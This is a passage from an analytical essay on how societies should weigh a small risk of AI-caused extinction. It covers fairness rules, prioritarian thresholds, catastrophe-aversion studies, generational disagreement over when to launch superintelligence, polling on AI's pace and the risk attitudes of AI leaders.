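The obvious reason not to be indifferent is that extinction would also prevent future people from being born. After the certain loss, 7.92 billion people survive and can have children. If another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, a 1 percent chance of extinction means a billion fewer births in expectation, more than 12 times the expected deaths among the living. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad that happy people never exist, but anyone who gives this even modest weight has a strong reason to prefer the certain loss. If we leave future people out, the answer depends on what we think is fair and whether we judge fairness before or after the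 event.

### Fair chances and equal results

Judging ex ante means looking at people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while judging ex post means looking at how their lives turn out. Mongin and Pivato explain that the Pareto principle has a version for each, because people can agree about a gamble or about its results.

Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the difference with a coin toss that decides whether two people live or die. (The names are added here.)

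| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Fair draw | Ann lives, Bob dies | Bob lives, Ann dies |
| Favouritism | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |

All three cases have one expected death, so a utilitarian ranks them equally. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, would rank the fair draw above favouritism, as in the earlier example of tossing a coin for scarce medicine. On his view, it matters that the 80 million come from a random draw, because the same number of deaths would be much less fair if everyone knew in advance that the victims would all live in one country. But his view doesn't favour either the fair draw or the shared fate over the other, because Ann and Bob each have an even chance of dying in both.

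After the event, the shared fate is the most equal of the three. Rheinberger and Treich note that outcomes are most equal when either everybody dies or nobody does. Extinction would also leave no one to grieve. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four had to fly and one of four planes had a hidden defect, they should all take the same plane. Each would still have a one in four chance of dying, but they would almost certainly not have to mourn each other. However, the US president and vice-president fly separately so that someone is left to govern, and extinction would leave nobody to carry on.

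Equality alone is therefore a poor guide. By that standard, killing everyone is better than killing all but one person, and just as good as killing no one. An egalitarian can avoid this by also caring how many people live, but then the number of survivors mostly determines which outcome they judge better.

Extinction would also leave people with unequal lifespans, even though everyone would die together. If everyone died today, the 20-year-old in the earlier example would have lived 20 years and the 75-year-old 75. Without AI, they could have expected to live to 80 and 85.

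### Spreading risk makes catastrophes likelier

Many people want to spread risk evenly and also to avoid catastrophes. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that these aims conflict, if avoiding catastrophes means preferring a narrower range of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths is the same.

Suppose Ann faces a 20 percent risk of death and Bob faces none. If half of Ann's risk moves to Bob, each faces an independent risk of 10 percent. The expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1 percent, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80 to 81 percent. The fairer arrangement makes the number of deaths more uncertain, and the same is true whenever two people's unequal risks are evened out in this way. Anyone who always wants to even out risks must therefore be willing to accept more uncertainty about how many people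 will die.

Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent, but extinction from AI would kill everyone together. In the 1 percent comparison, everyone has the same chance of dying under either option. Society could therefore choose the certain loss and keep people's chances equal, though the outcome would be unequal because some would die and others would live. Keeney and Winkler later distinguished these two kinds of equality as ex ante and ex post risk equity in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985).

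### Two ways to favour the worse-off

A prioritarian rule gives extra weight to the worse-off. One simple version takes the square root of each person's welfare and adds up the results. The first year of life then counts for as much as the nine years from age 16 to 25, because each raises the square root by 1.

For the three people aged 20, 40 and 75, the figures are as follows.

| Age | Years left without AI | Square root | Years left if AI succeeds | Square root |
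|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 80 | 8.94 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 60 | 7.75 |
| 75 | 10 | 3.16 | 30 | 5.48 |
| Total | 110 | 17.23 | 170 | 22.17 |

The ex ante form takes the square root of each person's expected years. With a risk x of extinction, the 20-year-old expects (1 − x) × 80 years, and the square root of that is √(1 − x) × 8.94. The same factor applies to the other two people, so society is indifferent when

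√(1 − x) × 22.17 = 17.23

This makes √(1 − x) about 0.777 and 1 − x about 0.60, so the social threshold is 40 percent.

The ex post form takes the square root of the years each person actually gets, and only then averages over what might happen. The total is 22.17 if AI succeeds and zero if everyone dies, so society is indifferent when

(1 − x) × 22.17 = 17.23

The threshold is now 22 percent. The utilitarian threshold of 35 percent lies between the two.

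The ex ante form leaves each person's own threshold alone. A society made up entirely of 40-year-olds would still accept a 33 percent risk. What changes is how much each person counts, and the 75-year-old, who has the worst prospects and the most to gain in proportion, counts for more. (Bostrom's prioritarian case for an earlier launch has the same basis.)

The ex post rule adds caution on everyone's behalf. Extinction leaves people with no years, and the square root gives each year the most weight when people have the fewest. Under this rule, a society of 40-year-olds would accept a risk of only 18 percent, even though they would all be equal whatever happened. Suppose the true risk for the mixed group is 24 percent. Going ahead would give all three people more expected years, with even the 20-year-old's rising from 60 to 60.8, but the ex post rule would still forbid it.

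Counting the years that people have already lived narrows the gap. The square roots then add up to 27.11 without AI, where the three live to 80, 80 and 85. They add up to 30.25 if AI succeeds, and to 19.46 if everyone dies at 20, 40 and 75. Society is indifferent when

(1 − x) × 30.25 + x × 19.46 = 27.11

which gives 29 percent. Extinction weighs less heavily because nobody ends up with zero. The ex ante threshold falls to just under 35 percent, slightly below the utilitarian one, because the 75-year-old has had the longest life and no longer counts as the worst-off. The extra risk that the ex ante rule allowed therefore came entirely from ignoring past years.

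Neither form distinguishes between the two 1 percent risks described at the start. To distinguish them, a rule has to depend on how everyone fares together in each outcome.

### Fleurbaey's alternative

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a rule that does so. Like the egalitarians who object to the Pareto principle, he thinks society should judge gambles by their results. When a gamble is certain to make some people rich and others poor, society can reject it without knowing who will be rich, because it already knows how unequal the result will be.

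This argument fails when everyone shares the same fate, because nobody knows in advance whether the outcome will be good or bad. Fleurbaey concludes that society should then accept any gamble that raises everyone's expected welfare. The ex post prioritarian rule violates this principle when it stops a society of 40-year-olds from taking a risk they would all accept.

His solution is to find, for each possible outcome, the equal level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then to take the expected value of those levels. With square roots, we average the square roots and square the result. For the three people, this gives 33 years without AI, 54.6 if it succeeds and zero after extinction. The threshold is 1 − 33/54.6, or 40 percent, the same as under the ex ante rule. (If past years count, it is 34 percent.)

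Under the rule, a 1 percent chance of extinction is better than the certain death of 1 percent of people. If everyone has 40 years left, the chance of extinction is equivalent to everyone having 39.6 years left, and the certain deaths are equivalent to everyone having 39.2. The certain death of 1 percent of people is therefore about as bad as a 2 percent chance that everyone dies. By the same calculation, the certain death of half of humanity is as bad as a 75 percent chance of extinction, which is very hard to believe when the surviving half could rebuild.

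Fleurbaey ranks a hazard that is certain to kill one of two people as worse than separate risks to both, and separate risks as worse than a shared one. He admits that the second ranking is less intuitive, but attributes this to an "illusion of 'catastrophe avoidance'". He thinks catastrophes seem especially bad only because they may endanger later generations, and his model can include those generations. But the model also assumes a fixed set of people who will ever exist, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. For AI, the threat to later generations, which he sets aside, is probably the most important concern.

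Another drawback of the rule is that people unaffected by a risk can change whether society should accept it. Even the dead can, if the calculation includes them. Fleurbaey proves that an obvious way to prevent this would rule out aversion to inequality. If society must approve whenever one group shares a favourable gamble equally and everyone else's welfare stays the same, his basic rationality condition then forces it to use a weighted sum of utilities. In defence of counting the dead, he says it may be reasonable to worry about present people ending up worse off than their ancestors, much as advocates of sustainability do.

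### Evidence on catastrophe aversion

Nuclear engineers began to argue in the 1970s that the public dreads one large accident more than many small ones with the same total deaths. Safety rules can reflect this attitude, for example by requiring accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer.

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they summarized, 13 point to the opposite preference, three are mixed and three show aversion.

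In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Under one, 400 people would certainly die. The other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 22 percent chose the certain result, compared with 72 percent when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. James Druckman later described the outcomes both ways at once, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

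Other studies described the losses as deaths and varied the numbers. At least 70 percent of Baruch Fischhoff's participants chose the gamble for each set of numbers. In a survey about the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

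One experiment tested a comparison close to the one at the start, but with separate risks instead of a shared one. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it was better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or let each of the 100 face an independent 1 percent risk of death. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the question in *Equity in Social Risk*, 42 of 53 participants chose the separate risks.

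Keller and Sarin also asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion because equal doses make the death toll slightly less predictable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal doses, and participants almost always chose the option they rated fairer, so they were almost certainly choosing on fairness.

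Catastrophe aversion also depends on the kind of danger. A Japanese-led study of power generation found it when the risk was a nuclear accident. Rheinberger found the reverse for road accidents, where people treated ten times as many deaths as only about seven times as bad. In another study, 22 senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety, and other concerns may have influenced their answers.

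These studies provide fairly little evidence about extinction. Most of them involved fewer than 1,000 people. One went up to 200 million deaths and still found no aversion, but in every study most of humanity survived. The choices were also hypothetical. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dislike condemning someone to certain death, and that they become numb to large numbers. A dislike of condemning individuals might carry over to extinction, but numbness is a reason not to base policy on people's intuitions about huge losses. If the type of danger matters as much as these results suggest, AI is probably more like a nuclear accident than a car crash.

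The survey of Australians also doesn't show whether those who refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe did so out of catastrophe aversion, because it didn't offer them the same benefits for a separate 1 percent risk to each person.

### An evolutionary reason to fear shared risks

A biological argument suggests that people should fear shared risks more than separate ones. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) traces it to earlier work by Robson. For example, two family lines might consist of parents who reproduce alone and have either one child or three, with equal chances. In the first line, each parent's luck is independent, so the average is two children and the line doubles every generation. In the second, all parents of a generation have the same luck, so the line either stays the same size or triples. After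 ten generations, five of them lucky, the second line has grown 243-fold and the first 1,024-fold.

If each person is equally likely to have one child or three, and their risks are separate, growth depends on the logarithm of the average number of children, which is ln 2, or 0.69. If everyone shares the same risk, growth depends on the average of the logarithms, which is (ln 1 + ln 3)/2, or 0.55. Natural selection should therefore favour people who avoid shared risks, even when their own chances are the same. The difference is greatest when bad luck kills everyone. Losing a random 1 percent of its members in each generation barely slows a growing line, but a 1 percent risk in each generation that they all die together gives the line a 63 percent chance of dying out within 100 generations.

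The argument is less general than this suggests. Robatto and Szentes showed that the difference vanishes if populations grow continuously and age doesn't affect births or deaths. Robson and Samuelson restore the difference by letting birth and death rates depend on age, but its direction then varies. In their model, rare shared changes in birth rates slow population growth when they affect older people. Rare shared changes in death rates speed it up, compared with a constant death rate at the average level. The death-rate result is the opposite of what the argument needs, but it doesn't cover extinction because these changes always leave survivors.

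A more basic difficulty is that natural selection requires some family lines to outgrow others. An event that killed all humans would have ended the cautious lines along with the bold ones, so it could not have favoured caution. People may have evolved to fear droughts or epidemics that threatened their whole family, and that fear may extend to human extinction, but only as a by-product. Even if evolution favoured a fear, that does not show that society should act on it.

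Laboratory evidence is mixed. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report experiments in which people were more averse to shared risks, even when only the others in the room shared them. But Rheinberger and Treich cite a study in which people paid more to insure against separate losses than against shared ones, which suggests that losing money hurts less when everyone else loses too.

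Evolution might also help explain why people differ so much in risk aversion. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) presents a model in which a population facing shared risks grows fastest when its members have different attitudes to risk. Growth is close to its fastest when the members' coefficients of relative risk aversion (gamma) are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

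Growiec and Prettner point out that children can live on when only their parent dies. From this and the evolutionary argument, they conclude that humanity may tolerate less risk of extinction than a person would tolerate of their own death. They don't model this directly, but suggest that any extra fear of extinction would add to the discount rate.

That shortcut can give the wrong answer for a one-off risk. With a gamma of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, increasing the discount rate from 1 to 3 percent a year raises the risk their planner accepts from 0.22 to 0.28 percent. A greater fear of extinction would make the planner more willing to risk it, because a higher discount rate also reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Giving extinction a value below that of an ordinary death, as the woman who set it at −20 did, avoids this problem.

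## Young and old: the conflict over pace

Most real arguments about advanced AI are about how fast to develop it, but almost all the calculations so far have treated it as something a society either develops now or gives up for good. If research makes AI safer each year, even someone who badly wants the technology may prefer to wait, and how long it makes sense for them to wait depends on how soon they are likely to die.

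### When to stop waiting

Suppose a society can launch superintelligence whenever it likes, and each year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a proportion k. Until the launch, a person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes. To keep the algebra short, suppose they care only about reaching the good future and give no value to the years before it. (If success brings Bostrom's 1,400 years, a decade or two of ordinary life is a small part of what is at stake.)

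Let P be the current risk. If the person waits another year, they may die in the meantime, but this loses them the good future only if the launch would have gone well. The cost of waiting is therefore m × (1 − P). The benefit is the fall in risk, k × P. They should launch when the two are equal:

k × P = m × (1 − P)

Solving for P gives the risk at which they would launch:

P = m/(m + k)

A formula in Bostrom's appendix reduces to this one when very few people die after a successful launch. Today's risk affects how long the person waits, but not the level of risk at which they stop waiting.

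The table applies the rule to the three people with 60, 40 and 10 years left. The risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Age | Yearly chance of death | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 60 | 14% | 17 years |
| 40 | 1 in 40 | 20% | 14 years |
| 75 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 5 years |

With 1,400 years on offer, these three people hardly disagreed about whether to launch, but they disagree a lot about when. The 20-year-old and the 75-year-old are each much less likely to reach the good future if the other picks the date. The 75-year-old's chance is 31 percent on their own date and 15 percent on the 20-year-old's. The 20-year-old's chance is 64 percent on their own date and 46 percent on the 75-year-old's.

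The gap between how long the young and the old would wait depends heavily on how fast AI gets safer. If the risk fell by 50 percent a year, the 20-year-old would wait about six years and the 75-year-old three. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, the 20-year-old would wait 25 years, while the 75-year-old would launch immediately, at a risk of 80 percent.

This makes some pauses much less divisive than others. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there, often for a few months or years. If he is right about the speed of progress, young and old should want pauses of fairly similar length then. They would disagree much more about a pause today, when research is slower.

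The rule assumes an enormous gain in lifespan. When the gain is smaller, the years before the launch matter too, and Bostrom's full formula gives a launch risk equal to the person's go/no-go threshold multiplied by m/(m + k). If success adds only 20 years, the three people's thresholds are 25, 33 and 67 percent. They would launch at risks of about 4, 7 and 33 percent, after longer waits of 31, 25 and 9 years.

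### When the chance of death rises with age

A real 20-year-old's chance of dying this year is far below 1 in 60. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes everyone would have after a successful launch, so launching today would not improve their chance of surviving the year. They would gain the extra life decades from now, when they would otherwise be old.

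The rule still works if m stands for the person's chance of death at the time of the launch. Suppose this chance is 0.07 percent at age 20 and doubles every ten years. The 20-year-old and the 40-year-old then have about as many years left as before, and the 75-year-old has 14 years left. The 20-year-old would wait 28 years, until the risk from launching was below 5 percent. The 40-year-old would wait 20 years and launch at a risk of about 10 percent, and the 75-year-old would wait eight years and launch at a risk of 36 percent.

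Everyone waits longer than in the table, mainly because people are less likely to die in the next few years than in later ones. The gap in waiting time between the youngest and the oldest grows from about 12 years to 20. Bostrom's models use constant death rates, so they probably understate the conflict between generations.

### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things being equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The poor and miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds.

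Bostrom also lists people with high discount rates among those who would favor a shorter wait, but this is true only if AI also makes life better. His tables include a case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If life after success is no better than it is now, the best wait rises from 10.4 years at a low discount rate to 12.5 at a high one. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait falls from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

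Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worse off should launch AI earlier than a utilitarian would. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and that their younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it. This is his reply to the objection that poor people, being younger, might have more years left and want to wait longer.

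Age makes the argument harder, because it is not obvious whether a 20-year-old or a 75-year-old is worse off. Bostrom considers four views.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | Mostly older people, in rich countries | Earlier |
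| Dying before about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Later |

Bostrom rejects the idea that what matters is how long someone has lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill both at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. This is convincing, but both patients would have equally short lives without the drug, so we can infer little from the example about a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old.

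Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. He expects decades of medical progress to lengthen young people's lives even without superintelligence. If recent trends continue in rich countries, he estimates, people now aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives. The priority this view gives to older people depends on that forecast. Without such progress, older people would have the longer expected total lives, because they have already survived the ages at which some others die. In the earlier example, the 75-year-old could expect to reach 85 and the other two only 80.

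On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much beyond it adds little. On a strict version, longer life would be almost no reason to launch AI, although AI could still make life better. An early launch would also look very unfair, because it would risk depriving young people of decades that they still need and that old people have already had.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which AI might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Survivors were even less willing to give up time when researchers asked again a year later.

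The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whose claim is stronger. Someone can accept that another year is worth as much to a 75-year-old as to a 20-year-old and still think it unfair to endanger the 20-year-old's chance of reaching 75. Bostrom mentions one such view, "fair innings", in a footnote. He points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but he gives no argument against applying the view today.

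### Prospects or results

Bostrom claims that giving priority to the worse off brings the launch forward. Whether it does also depends on whether society judges people's prospects (ex ante) or what actually happens to them (ex post). In the go/no-go example, the ex ante rule allowed a higher risk than the utilitarian sum did and the ex post rule allowed a lower one, and the choice between them affects timing in a similar way.

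Using the constant death rates in the first table, a utilitarian who adds up the three people's chances of reaching the good future would launch after about eleven and a half years, at a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. An ex ante prioritarian who adds up the square roots of those chances would launch after about ten years, at a 29 percent risk. The prioritarian launches earlier because the 75-year-old, who has the lowest chance, gets more weight, as Bostrom predicts.

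An ex post prioritarian should generally want a later launch than a utilitarian, because dying soon in a failed launch is the worst thing that can happen to anyone. The prioritarian's calculation is the same as a utilitarian's would be if everyone valued each extra year of life less than the last, and Bostrom's models show that such people should wait longer. In one case, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a mild version of this preference increases the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

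### Grandparents and grandchildren

People also care about their families, so an old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person might want an earlier one for a grandparent's. Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

The effects of family ties on the preferred pace may cancel out on average, but these ties also shrink the conflict. If the 75-year-old and the 20-year-old were grandparent and grandchild, and each cared about the other's chance of reaching the good future as much as their own, they would agree to launch after ten years, at a risk of just under 30 percent. That is about five years later than the grandparent would choose alone and seven years earlier than the grandchild would. Many people would put a grandchild's life before their own, but probably fewer would do the same for a grandparent. If so, the agreed launch would come later.

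Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only ties between people alive now. Häggström also cares about future generations, and nothing offsets this concern, because people who don't yet exist can't want an earlier launch for his sake, as a grandchild can for a grandparent. Häggström is 58 and strongly opposes rushing, so he is an exception to the idea that older people should want speed.

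A commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper calculated how a modest concern for future generations would change the best time to launch. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's simplest timing model is after eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

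This is a strong objection, because the sacrifice is small and removes two-thirds of the danger. But older people who made the same sacrifice could wait less extra time. In the example that starts at 80 percent, a 20-year-old who gave up a tenth of their chance of reaching the good future could wait 13 years longer, while a 75-year-old could wait only about four years longer. Even if everyone cared equally about future generations, young and old would disagree about the date.

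### Living longer without superintelligence

Another commenter complained that the paper takes the point of view of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. A 30-year-old has less reason to gamble, because they might live to see other advances in biology that greatly extend life. Bostrom does model falling death rates. In one example, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, and it might then be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is.

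Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but said that progress had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause later rather than now. If the treatments are 30 years away, they would do little for a 75-year-old, so hope of medical progress should widen the gap between generations.

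Bostrom also pointed to dangers other than ageing, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these added one percentage point to everyone's yearly chance of death, the 20-year-old in the first table would wait 13 years instead of 17, and the 75-year-old's wait would hardly change. Dangers that threaten everyone equally therefore narrow the disagreement between young and old. Bostrom said that even his approach would favour a much slower pace if people could be safe both individually and collectively.

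### What the polls show

Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to say that AI development is moving too fast. If people followed their own narrow interests and shared Bostrom's assumptions, the old would instead be the most in favor of speed. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans aged 65 and over thought development was too fast, compared with 64 percent of adults under 30. In another poll about three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of people under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of those 45 and over.

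The generations agreed more than they differed, since most people of every age in both polls thought AI was moving too fast. In a later poll, only 8 percent of Americans thought it was moving too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Older Australians are also more sceptical, though the gap has narrowed. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023) reports that 64 percent of people aged 65 and over held that belief, compared with 51 percent of those under 35. By October 2025, Roy Morgan put the figure at 68 percent for the oldest group and at least 62 percent in every age group.

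These polls are a reason not to assume that older people will push for speed. They don't refute Bostrom, though, because he was describing what would serve people's interests. He notes that what people say they want may differ from this, because they may hold different beliefs about AI, care about others or misjudge their own interests. The poll questions were also about AI in general, and someone who thinks chatbots are spreading too fast might still want a cure for ageing as soon as possible.

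### Why older people might want to go slower

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the reason. In the 2025 Roy Morgan poll, 21 percent of Australians aged 65 and over thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years, the lowest share of any age group. The highest was 32 percent, among people aged 25 to 34.

Worry about jobs doesn't explain it either, since most people over 65 have retired. In YouGov's first May poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, compared with 51 percent of all adults. Poll results on the wider job market are mixed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about job losses, whereas CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect them.

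Distrust of companies may be turning young people against AI, but it can't easily explain why older people are more opposed to the current pace. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29 to 41 percent. But in a February poll by YouGov (2026), young adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI itself.

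A better explanation may be that older people expect less from AI. In YouGov's first May poll, 45 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was at least somewhat likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Younger people are also more likely to say they have benefited from it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 45 percent of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, compared with 26 percent of all voters.

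Low expectations of how much life AI would add could easily reverse the model's prediction. A 75-year-old who has ten years left and expects AI to add only one more would have a threshold of 9 percent, and by the full formula would not launch until the risk had fallen to 4.5 percent. A 20-year-old who accepted Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years would launch when the risk was about 14 percent.

But Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that young adults were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years: 48 percent of those under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Young people may expect AI to do harm and still find its pace normal because they use it more.

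Concern for grandchildren might also make older people cautious, but none of these polls tested that. A fairer test of the model would be to offer people a specific number of extra years at a stated risk of catastrophe, as SARA did, and compare the answers by age. Researchers could also compare older people who have grandchildren with those who don't.

### Votes for the old and none for children

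The typical voter is older than the typical person because children can't vote and, in many countries, older people are more likely to turn out. Yet children have the most years at stake. A 10-year-old with 70 years left would lose seven times as many years in a catastrophe as a 75-year-old with 10 left.

If people voted for the launch date that suited them best, excluding children from the vote would bring the launch forward. Among the three adults in the first table, the 40-year-old has the median view, so a majority would launch after 14 years at a risk of 20 percent. If two 10-year-olds could vote too, the 20-year-old would have the median view, and the launch would come three years later at a risk of 14 percent.

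Parents can vote with their children in mind, and many probably do. Some reformers would also give parents an extra vote for each child. Neither approach represents people who are not yet born.

For now, an older electorate may favour children's interests. If older voters are the most likely to think AI is moving too fast, a government that listens to them has more reason to slow it down. But this could change quickly if older people came to believe that superintelligence would cure ageing within their lifetimes. They vote in large numbers, and they would then have the strongest personal reason to want AI developed quickly.

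Bostrom worries about the opposite problem, that leaders who are never very old or very sick may always prefer to delay the launch, and so may their successors. With a death rate that doubles every ten years, a 50-year-old leader today would plan to launch in about 17 years. If a new 50-year-old took over each year, the launch would come in 27 years. Even then, the delay would end if AI kept getting safer. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that the danger is greater if a single country or an international body is in control.

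## Who decides in practice

A welfare function limits the risk only if someone with the power to stop AI development applies it. Otherwise, whoever can build the technology decides how much risk to accept.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to accept the risk. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition or geopolitics might also push them to accept it. They call this way of combining preferences "dictatorial" because a handful of people's attitudes replace everyone else's. Humanity could then act as if it were far bolder than the average person. They suggest representing this boldness with a gamma of 1 or less, which in their model can raise the acceptable risk from below 1 percent to 45 percent.

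If any one person can go ahead alone, the person with the highest risk threshold decides. Among the three people aged 20, 40 and 75, that is the 75-year-old, whose threshold is 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for the median voter.

A few people have faced a decision like this before. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls that in 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could know such a small probability so precisely, because the real danger was that the physicists' model was wrong. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, released two and a half times as much energy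 as its designers had calculated.

### What AI leaders say and do

Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent. The figures come from a campaign group's list of public remarks, so they may not all refer to the same event or period. Even 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. According to SIEPR, Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that meanwhile "there will be great companies created with serious machine learning".

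Someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and builds AI anyway does not necessarily have a threshold for acceptable risk above 20 percent, because AI leaders have rivals who might build it if they didn't.

Jones told SIEPR that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would refuse. But neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner give any measurement of these entrepreneurs' attitudes to risk. Their careers are weak evidence, because a willingness to lose money and years of work on a company is little guide to a person's attitude to their own death, and even less to their attitude to everyone's death. We also hear mostly about the founders whose gambles succeeded.

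Some recent conduct by AI leaders doesn't fit the view that they simply like risk. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

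*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that a person's general attitude to risk may matter less than their position in a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

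Participants' risk preferences, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. In the later rounds, which included 338 people, participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these later analyses, so the results need repeating. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. But if real races work similarly, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change little.

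### Would owners take the risk for money?

Under log utility, the hope of becoming very rich is a weak explanation for why the owners of AI companies accept the danger. Most of them are rich already, so each extra dollar would add little to their welfare.

Someone who consumes $4 million a year, 100 times the US average, has a value-of-life ratio of 6 + ln(100), or about 10.6. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the condition g > vδ means AI would have to raise their consumption by more than 10.6 percent a year to be worth running at all. At 10 percent growth, they would never switch it on, while the average American would run it for 40 years.

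Owners' wealth could grow much faster than the rest of the economy, but they would need a far larger gain than the average American to accept the same risk. The average American would accept a one-off risk of 40 percent to become 55 times richer. The owner would have to become nearly 1,200 times richer, and consume about $4.7 billion a year, to accept that risk. With a gamma of 2, the owner would accept a risk of only about one in 700, even for unlimited wealth.

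Wealth alone should therefore make owners more cautious than the public. But the calculation covers only what they spend on themselves, and someone might want a fortune to gain power, give it away or have more than their rivals.

### Other motives

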